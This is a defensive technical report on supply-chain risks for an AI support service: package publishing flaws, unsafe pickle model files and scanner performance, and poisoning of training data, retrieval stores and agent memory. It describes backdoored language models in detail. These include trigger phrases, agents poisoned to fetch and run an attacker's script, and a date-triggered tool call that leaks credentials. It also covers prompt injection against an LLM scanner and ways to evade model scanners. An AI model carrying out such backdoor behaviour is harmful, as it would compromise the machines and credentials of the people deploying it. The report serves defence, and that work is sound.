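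If a build uses a lockfile, an attack can reach it only through an update, and the waiting period applies to that update. The waiting period also applies when developers install a tool by hand, if the company sets it for the whole laptop and not just one project.

Waiting to install new releases works only if someone else finds the malware first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and some of those would have come later if everyone had waited. But researchers can scan new uploads without installing them, so new releases would still be examined. Waiting is less effective against patient attackers. PromptMink's bait package had been available for months when Claude helped add it to a project.

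The wait delays urgent fixes. If the maintainers of the service's email library publish a fix for a serious flaw on a Monday, a strict seven-day wait leaves the service vulnerable until the following Monday, while attackers can study the fix. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the wait with vulnerability scanning and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default.

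The exemption should depend on an advisory, because someone who has stolen publishing rights can describe any release as urgent in its release notes. Sometimes the advisory appears after the fix, for example when GitHub takes weeks to review it, and the exemption won't apply automatically. The delay is still limited to seven days, and a person can shorten it by reading the changes and approving the version.

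### Trusted publishing and build provenance

LiteLLM and Cline both lost long-lived publishing tokens, which anyone who has them can use from any machine until they are revoked. Trusted publishing removes the need to store such a token. Maintainers first specify in the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived signed statement of its identity. If the statement matches the maintainers' settings, the registry returns a temporary publishing credential.

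npm has offered this since July 2025, and PyPI has a similar system. LiteLLM and Cline both adopted it after their incidents. The support service could use the same kind of identity statement to deploy to its cloud account, since GitHub lists cloud providers among the services that accept them.

Build provenance is a signed record that links a package to the source commit and the workflow run that produced it. Users can use it to check that a release came from the project's usual build. A release that suddenly lacks the record is suspicious because somebody may have uploaded it with a stolen token. GitHub describes researchers using a package's switch away from trusted publishing as a similar warning sign.

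Neither protects a project if an attacker can start the approved workflow. On 1 June 2026, an attacker with a Red Hat maintainer's account published more than 30 npm packages containing the Miasma worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the packages with valid provenance, and the protection on the main branch did not help because the attacker never touched that branch. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions with valid provenance.

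Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* argues that provenance shows where a build happened but "nothing about whether anyone authorised that build". It proposes using an optional npm setting that names a release environment. The project configures that environment on GitHub so that only a protected branch can use it. PyPI recommends a similar environment that requires a person's review before publication.

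Another safeguard is staged publishing. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces tokens that let a workflow submit a version but require a maintainer to approve it with two-factor authentication. If the token used to publish Cline 2.3.0 had been stage-only, the person who published it would also have needed a maintainer's approval. From January 2027, npm plans to block direct publishing by tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

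### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted publishing also depends on how the registry identifies a repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw it called SlugFest. Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026) explains that npm matched a new trusted publisher by the repository's name, such as northlake/tools, rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainers renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package without stealing anything. Abandoned publisher names on model hubs create the same problem.

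npm recorded the permanent number at the first successful release, so the flaw affected only settings that maintainers had created but never used for one. Bloom found more than 1,500 packages with such settings, with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages fewer than 7,000 downloads per package, so most were probably minor, though a minor package can still be a transitive dependency of something important.

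Adebayo (2026) writes in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom also reports stopping a customer's AI agent from installing one of these packages. That shows agents do come across packages that an attacker could take over, but not that an attacker had taken over this one.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, released the fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publisher setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project successfully publishes with it. The first release ties the setting to the permanent number. npm also rejects publishing requests from workflows triggered by issue comments, which removes another way for a stranger's text to lead to a release.

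A dependency scanner wouldn't have helped with SlugFest, because a hijacked release would have had the right package name and come from the right registry. Its provenance might also have been valid, since a genuine workflow in the stranger's repository would have built it. The seven-day wait would still have given others time to notice the hijack.

### A checklist for the pipeline

The company can work through these steps in order. The first three deal with text from strangers, and the rest protect the release and the packages that go into it.

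1. List every workflow that an outsider can start or whose input an outsider can write. Two Python Software Foundation developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), warn that some triggers let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets. Issue titles, comments and branch names all count as input.

2. Remove command execution from any agent that reads this input. The labelling agent returns a label, and a script applies it. If a task does need commands, a maintainer should start the agent after reading the issue.

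3. Give that workflow as little access as possible. It needs permission to label issues and a model key with a spending limit. It should run on a separate machine from the release and have no right to write to a shared cache. GitHub added a setting for limiting cache access in September 2026, as Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, reports.

4. Run the release by itself. Tests, scans and publishing each get an isolated environment, and only the publishing step can reach the publishing credentials. It doesn't use the cache or run an agent.

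5. Pin every tool the pipeline downloads, including security scanners, to a full commit identifier or a hash. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of lockfiles for workflows, which do this even where the workflow refers to a movable label. Someone still has to review the tool first.

6. Replace long-lived publishing tokens with trusted publishing, and restrict it to one workflow, one protected branch and an environment that needs a person's approval. After deleting an old token, try to use it. Cline's team would have discovered its mistake that way.

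7. Check the trusted-publisher settings whenever someone renames, transfers or deletes a repository. Delete settings that nobody uses.

8. Install application packages from a lockfile with hashes, and set a seven-day wait for updates on laptops and in the build system. Let security fixes skip the wait if an advisory confirms them or a reviewer has read the changes.

9. Save the exact package versions that each build installed, and keep the record after the temporary machine is gone. Without it, the company can't tell whether a build at 11:00 on the day of an attack installed the malicious version.

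10. Publish a security contact and have a named person read the messages. Khan's first report reached Cline 27 days before the issue that probably led to the theft.

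## Loading model files without running an attacker's code

The pipeline's lockfile and waiting period cover the support service's packages but not assist-7b, the model the company downloaded from a hub and fine-tuned. In some file formats, loading a model runs code from the file, so a malicious model can steal access keys just as a malicious package can.

### Why loading a model can run code

While a program uses a model, its memory holds the weights as large arrays of numbers, called tensors, along with objects that describe how the layers connect. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) defines serialization as converting this data into a format that a program can store or send. Deserialization reverses the process.

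Python's built-in format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out one at a time. Most instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out the ones that import or call a function or class, or change an existing object.

Libraries need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects. For example, a harmless file might import the function that builds a tensor and call it with the stored numbers. Python follows the instructions in the same way when a malicious file imports a function that runs system commands and calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of the program loading it.

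Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that people have publicised this danger since 2011. PyTorch nevertheless made pickle its official model format in 2018. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that pickle is appealing because its files are compact and can save an object's methods as well as its data.

### Formats that store only data

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a model file format that contains no instructions to execute. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. Other formats are safer than pickle but less safe than safetensors.

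| Format | What the file holds | Can the file run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design |
| safetensors | A header and raw numbers | No |
| GGUF, common for language models | Metadata and raw numbers | No known way |
| Keras archive | A JSON description of the layers, and the weights | Safe mode should prevent it, but has had flaws |
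| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, and the weights | Yes, through some of the operations |
| ONNX | A graph limited to predefined operations | Unlikely |

Loading an untrusted SavedModel file is risky because some TensorFlow operations can read files or use the network. TensorFlow's developers warn against it, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* is more favorable, calling SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle because the format can't directly run arbitrary Python code.

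Even with safetensors, the program needs code that defines the model's architecture. For common designs, the installed library provides it. For a new design, the publisher often puts Python files next to the weights, and the library runs them if the developer sets `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. An attacker can copy a good model, leave its weights untouched and change only the Python files. A developer who checks only the format of the weights would miss the change.

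A repository may also contain a pickle file that nobody needs. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle copy for older programs. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. These files have no effect until a program loads them.

Finally, the loading library can have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found six across Keras and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Both store a model's structure as JSON, but their loaders turned parts of that JSON back into function calls. One flaw let an attacker present an ordinary Python function as a model layer in a Keras file. Another made Keras silently ignore safe mode for older files. The Keras developers fixed that flaw, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode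 as a security boundary.

A data-only format also can't prevent harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained a total of 9,544 pickle files. The most popular file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

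Kellas and colleagues reported a much higher share, 44.9%, for March 2025. They included popular repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked doubtful files. Together, the figures suggest that most new models avoid pickle while many older ones still use it, but because the methods differ, they don't show that pickle's share fell from 45% to 9% in a year. A company that picks a recent language model will probably have a choice of format.

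### Restricted loaders

If a model is available only as pickle, a restricted loader can block the dangerous instructions. PyTorch's version, the weights-only loader, permits a short list of functions and stops with an error if the file uses any other. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones.

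Their own tool, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code and makes a separate list of the functions its models need. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, but it wrongly blocked 51 harmless ones, about a fifth of the harmless models.

That average is a poor guide for any one company, because 44 of the 51 were models for YOLO, a family of image-recognition systems. The weights-only loader's failures were just as concentrated. They all came from four of the sixteen libraries tested, and it loaded every model from the other twelve, including 76 from sentence_transformers, a popular text library. A developer can find out in minutes whether the company's library is affected. The support service's language model would probably load.

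The bigger practical risk is that somebody turns the restriction off when a model fails to load. Some libraries turn it off for their users. For example, the loading function in flair, a text-processing library, disables the weights-only loader because flair models need functions that the loader doesn't allow. An attacker can also use a model card to tell users to turn the restriction off, and the request looks normal because some honest publishers make it too.

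### Scanners that look for suspicious functions

A model-file scanner examines a file without loading it. Scanners that use a denylist, such as ModelScan, search for functions known to be dangerous. Attackers can instead use a function that isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues found 133 usable ones in Python and common libraries.

Fickling flags everything that isn't on its allowlist. The default list contains only a few basic functions, so Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models in Qin and colleagues' benchmark. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist with a blocklist and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. Liu and colleagues doubt that most users have the expertise to do so.

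Qin and colleagues found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 pickle files. The site had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. The site's scanners can also miss attacks. Digregorio and colleagues found that models exploiting the Keras and Skops flaws they had found could pass them. A buyer shouldn't rely on a safe or unsafe label alone.

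Scanners also fail to reach a verdict more often than their accuracy figures suggest. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of synthetic files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave no verdict on 68 of the 135 groups, including 48 malicious ones. ModelAudit gave a verdict on every group and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

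Many of the harmless files used custom functions that a cautious scanner has good reason to flag, so these rates don't predict results on real models. In this test, a script that treated ModelScan's unfinished scans as clean would have let 48 malicious groups through.

### Checking how a file uses a function

Most of the 21 files that Hugging Face wrongly labelled unsafe were YOLO models that use getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. YOLO needs it to rebuild the part of the model that detects objects in images. An attacker can also use getattr to fetch a function that runs commands, so a scanner can't tell whether a file is safe just by finding getattr in it.

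Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows what the file does with each such function. It runs the routine instructions but only records the dangerous ones, so the attacker's code never runs. It then removes the routine steps from the record, which shortens it by 89% on average, and has a language model judge whether the rest is a normal way to rebuild a model.

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files that each tool could scan.

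| Scanner | Files scanned | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 s |
| ModelScan | 79% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.2 s |
| PickleScan | 98% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.2 s |
| Fickling | 99% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 s |

DITTO's lead may be smaller on other files, because the benchmark includes the files in which the researchers first studied the other scanners' weaknesses. The result also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the default model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the default model described normal behaviour but still classified the file as malicious.

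Using a language model also exposes the scanner to prompt injection, since an attacker can put text for the model in the pickle file. Qin and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, and DITTO still recognised the attack. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### Running the model under observation

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads a model in a monitored process, gives it a test input and records the resulting requests to the operating system. It links each request to the model operation that caused it, which separates the model's actions from the library's normal activity. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern matches when a model reads a private key, connects to an outside address and sends data there. For most patterns, reading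 a sensitive file leads to a match only if something harmful follows.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield and several scanners on Kellas and colleagues' test models. The table also includes Kellas and colleagues' results for the two restricted loaders.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loader | Fixed allowlist | 84 | 95 |
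| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other patterns | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Observation | 47 | 0 |

Nine of ModelShield's 37 misses show a real weakness. Those models needed Windows or packages that the test machine lacked, and an attack that doesn't run during the test may still run on the victim's machine. The same applies to code that waits for a certain date or input. The other 28 misses are less serious. In 23 of them the code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Four models had broken code, and one contained no attack.

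Fickling is not in the table because its results conflict. Ali and Case report that it caught 2 of the 84 malicious models, but Qin and colleagues found that it missed 1.2% of the malicious models in a benchmark that included nearly all of those 84. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. A company should therefore test a scanner in its own setup, with a harmless sample that the scanner ought to flag.

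### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. When the researchers ran other scanners on those 41, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged six of them and part of a seventh at the time.

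Most of the 41 were probably demonstrations by security researchers, judging by names such as "modelscan-bypass-timeit". Two were real malware. One was labeled as a version of the language model Qwen2 and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged this one, but it was still available in September 2026, as were 28 of the others.

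The comparison favours ModelShield, because it is based on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield itself found. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. They flagged 565, and a manual review confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had found only five of the eight, so the true number of malicious models is probably higher than 41. In a later scan of 224,164 models, which ran until 19 August, ModelShield found another 105 malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware.

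### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company screens 10,000 pickle files, of which three are malicious. That is close to the rate in Ali and Case's scan, although their scan also covered other formats. If a scanner detects 56% of malicious files and raises false alarms on 25.1% of harmless ones, the expected results are:

- malicious files flagged: 3 × 0.56 ≈ 1.7
- harmless files flagged: 9,997 × 0.251 ≈ 2,509

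Only about one in 1,500 flagged files would be malicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the flagged files would take more than 400 hours and would still miss one or two of the three malicious files. A clean result would lower the chance that a given file is malicious only from 3 in 10,000 to about 1.8 in 10,000.

The two PickleScan rates come from different samples. The 56% is its result on the 41 malicious models, and the 25.1% comes from 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' study. Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of those files and had marked the other 21 unsafe. Other measurements suggest that PickleScan would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary files.

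| Source of the false-alarm rate | Rate | False alarms among 9,997 harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan on Qin and colleagues' 706 files | 25.1% | about 2,500 |
| PickleScan on Kellas and colleagues' 252 models | 6.3% | about 630 |
| Static scanners combined, on 10,000 of Ali and Case's models | 5.6% | about 560 |
| DITTO on its own benchmark | 0.7% | about 70 |

The problem is most serious for hubs and for companies that screen models in bulk. The support service needs one model, so after a false alarm it only has to review that model or look for a safetensors version.

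ModelShield reduces false alarms but is slower, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model compared with about 2.3 for ModelScan. One machine can still check almost 5,000 models a day, so a hub could run it on new uploads.

### How attackers get around these checks

Attackers can evade scanners by choosing functions that aren't on a denylist, packing the pickle data in a way that the library can open but the scanner can't, or making the scanner crash before it finishes. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five common libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. Attackers have since used one of these published routes in the fake Qwen2 model, and Ali and Case know of no earlier example outside a laboratory.

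Some scanners have improved but still miss some attacks. When Ali and Case tested 29 published evasion methods, the best static scanner, ModelAudit, caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29, because the methods disguise the file but don't change what the code does when it runs.

Attackers can also move the harmful code out of the model file. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes attacks that put it in a separate module or package, which the model calls during loading. One version replaces a component that PyTorch's weights-only loader trusts, and the loader blocked only 39 of 1,000 such models.

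This version works only if the victim also installs the attacker's package, for example by following instructions in the model card. That is a reason to put every package recommended in a model card through the normal checks for new packages. Restricted loading is still worth using, since the loader blocked every model in the two versions that didn't tamper with a trusted component.

### What a dependency scan shows

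A dependency scanner can find known flaws in PyTorch and any other library that loads the model. If the service used Keras 3.8, for instance, the scanner could match it to CVE-2025-1550, the flaw that let a file present a Python function as a layer. Keras 3.9 fixed that flaw, and Keras 3.11.3 fixed CVE-2025-9905, the problem with safe mode and older files. Two of the Skops flaws have CVE numbers, and Skops 0.12.0 fixed both.

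The model file isn't listed among the software's dependencies, and even if an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) listed it, a scanner would find no match until someone reported the file. Updating the library doesn't make a pickle file safe, because loading one normally means running the instructions in it.

Software composition analysis also doesn't check how the company's code loads the model. A developer can turn off the weights-only loader or turn on trust_remote_code by changing one word, and the list of packages stays the same. Searching the company's code for these two settings takes seconds, and the build can run the search automatically.

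### The order of choices

The company should take the first of these options that works for its model.

1. Use a file that holds only data. The company downloads the safetensors version of assist-7b, sets the library to accept no other format and deletes any pickle files that came with it. It leaves trust_remote_code off. If the model can't run without the publisher's code, a developer reviews that code like a new package and pins the revision. The company also saves its own fine-tuned model as safetensors.

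2. If the model exists only as pickle, load it with the restricted loader in a current version of PyTorch. If the loader refuses, a developer finds out which function it rejected and why the model needs it. PyTorch lets users add a function to the list, which is much safer than turning the restriction off. The developer should add one only after confirming that it can't run commands or fetch others that do.

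3. If restricted loading is impossible, scan the file before anyone loads it. Two scanners that work differently are better than one, and an unfinished scan counts as a failure. The developer should also compare the file's size with what the model needs. The fake Qwen2 model should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was 10.2 kilobytes.

4. If the scans find nothing, load the file on an isolated, temporary machine with no access keys, customer data or outgoing network connection. The test should include a few questions to the model, because 19 of the 41 malicious models did their harm only after loading. The developer then saves the weights as safetensors, copies only that file off the machine and deletes the rest. Code that stayed inactive during the test can't come along, because the new file has no place for it.

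## Guarding against poisoned training data and backdoored models

A safetensors file can't run an attacker's code, but the model it stores may still behave in ways an attacker taught it. Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A dependency scanner won't detect the poisoned examples or a backdoor that nobody has reported.

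### How a model learns a trigger

During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token of each example more likely. Suppose the support-service company fine-tunes assist-7b on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, some taken from an outside help site. An intruder has added 100 pairs to that site. Each planted question mentions an invented product edition, "Larkspur", and each answer promises a full refund.

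The 9,900 clean examples teach the model to answer questions properly. None of them mentions Larkspur, so they don't weaken the link between that word and a refund. After training, a customer who types "Larkspur" may get a promise of a refund, while other customers get ordinary answers.

The company could measure the effect with two sets of test questions. Attack success is the share of questions containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Accuracy on clean input is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. The results in this table are invented.

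| Test | Model trained on clean examples | Model trained on the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary questions | 940 correct (94.0%) | 938 correct (93.8%) |
| 200 questions mentioning Larkspur | 0 refund promises (0%) | 180 refund promises (90%) |

An attacker wants both figures in the last column to be high. The company doesn't know the trigger, so it would normally run only the test with ordinary questions, where nobody would worry about two more wrong answers in a thousand.

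*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this problem with image models, starting with a classifier for handwritten digits. The backdoored models did as well as the best models on the user's own test images and failed only on inputs the attacker had chosen. The paper addresses the risk to customers who pay someone else to train a model or who download a trained one and fine-tune it, as the support-service company did.

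### Ways into the training data

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images later, when a site may have a new owner. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues searched ten such datasets for expired domain names that anyone could buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images.

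Far fewer images were enough to affect a model. In a private test, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model that misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also bought a few of the expired domains and counted requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the lists. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

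Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, where editors often revert vandalism within minutes. Datasets use snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even after an editor removes it from the live page. The researchers estimated from old edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits, and the estimate ignores the account bans and rate limits that a real attacker would face.

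Most training text comes from ordinary websites, many of which let strangers comment. To estimate how often a planted comment would reach a training set, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the tools that prepared an open dataset (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026).

| Stage | Share that passes |
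|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. One who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, because roughly 4% of those attempts would succeed. Both figures are probably too low for the live web, where many sites block automated posting.

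Coding models also learn from public code. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) describes a way to poison a code-suggestion model without showing it the complete insecure function call, so searching the training code for that call would miss the planted examples. These examples leave out one word of the call and teach the model to copy whatever word appears at a certain place earlier in the file. When a developer's file has the missing word there, such as in a common import statement, the model fills it in and suggests the insecure code.

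Fine-tuning sets are smaller and more private, but outsiders often write part of them. Companies often get such data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). In the support service's tickets, customers write the questions and staff write the answers, which makes poisoning harder. The company loses that protection if it starts training on its own model's answers, because a customer can manipulate those through prompt injection.

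An attacker who trains and publishes a model controls all of its training data. *SilentCall* (2026) presents an open-weight agent that works normally until the system date reaches 2026, then also makes a tool call that sends credentials to an outsider. The attacker doesn't have to do anything to trigger the call. A company that tested the agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

### How much poison is enough

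Earlier studies usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more poison. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each.

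Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

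The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table divides that by the total number of training tokens for each model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the researchers used for their main runs.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
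| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, that is one token in about 620,000. This doesn't show that 250 blog comments could sabotage a commercial model. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than these documents. Producing gibberish is also easy to teach and does little harm. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

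Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the support service's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A company therefore can't rely on diluting poisoned tickets with more clean ones.

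### Backdoors that make an agent run a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that could let an attacker take over a machine, which is more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish. They pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one memorised command is enough for many different attacks.

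The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a company's name, here "anthropic", which would appear on that company's machines anyway. The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

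| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance in a single attempt is lower, but counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that encounters the same trigger every working day, because the attacker needs only one success. On comparable tasks without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

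The attack's success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the attack with the company name succeeded on the largest model only 3.2% of the time. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary prose, such as commit messages, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as knowledge, which later training in tool use doesn't correct.

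The 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents by the researchers' ratio, much more poison than the gibberish experiments used. When they reduced it to 2,500 documents, the rare string still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, though they trained only one model at that level. The 250-document figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every kind of backdoor.

Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour one brand over another without a trigger, found the opposite trend with model size. Smaller models kept more of the effect after ordinary fine-tuning. At the highest dose, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Two differences between the studies may explain the opposite trends. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean training has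 more chances to change it than a rule that applies only to a rare trigger. Graf and colleagues also wrote their poison as questions and answers, which resembles the weaker of Hu and colleagues' two designs.

### Known cases in deployed systems

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The script sent his wallet's private key to a fake trading service, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that the attackers had published documentation for the fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. It is unclear whether the attackers were targeting people, search engines or training data.

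To find out how common such answers are, the researchers had models write plausible programming requests based on 28,570 scam pages that were still online. Four widely used models then wrote the code without a search tool, so any malicious address that wasn't in the request had to come from what the model had learned. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious link.

The researchers then tested seven newer models on 1,377 requests that had misled all four earlier models. The share of requests that led to malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini's rate was low largely because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the requests it completed, 22.3% led to malicious code, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

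An ordinary developer would not see these rates, because every request came from a scam page and the second set contained only the worst requests. About a quarter of that set named a scam address, but GPT-5 still produced malicious links for 213 (21%) of the 1,035 requests that named no such address. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Churilov's tests, described earlier, found the same problem with the names of malicious packages.

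| Attack | Evidence | Case in a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Scam links and malware names in training text | Audits of commercial models | One documented loss; the models reproduce the links |
| Buying expired domains | Domains bought and downloads counted, nothing poisoned | None found |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Estimate from edit records | None reported |
| Planted comments | Simulation on saved pages | None reported |
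| Gibberish after a trigger | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | None reported |
| Commands run by an agent | Models of up to 4 billion parameters | None reported |

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks in two image datasets by checking for images that had changed on domains that had changed owners, and found nothing malicious. For the other attacks, the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a working backdoor is hard to notice. Still, a company that has to set priorities should deal with malicious links first.

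### Poisoned retrieval stores and agent memory

Text that the model never trained on can also harm an application. The support service answers customers from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of help pages and solved tickets. Someone who can add or edit a document there can change the next customer's answer. Because this doesn't change the model's weights, their hash stays the same and even a perfect inspection of them would not detect the attack.

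Agents that save notes for themselves have a similar weakness. Chu describes an attack called MINJA, which plants false entries in an agent's memory using only queries. It planted them 98.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent later acted on them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied documents that make an agent save a harmful memory for later. When an attack worked, the model's attention to the attacker's text was higher relative to the rest of the document. A monitor could look for this pattern, but only if the company can read the model's internal activity, which it usually can't when the model runs on a supplier's servers.

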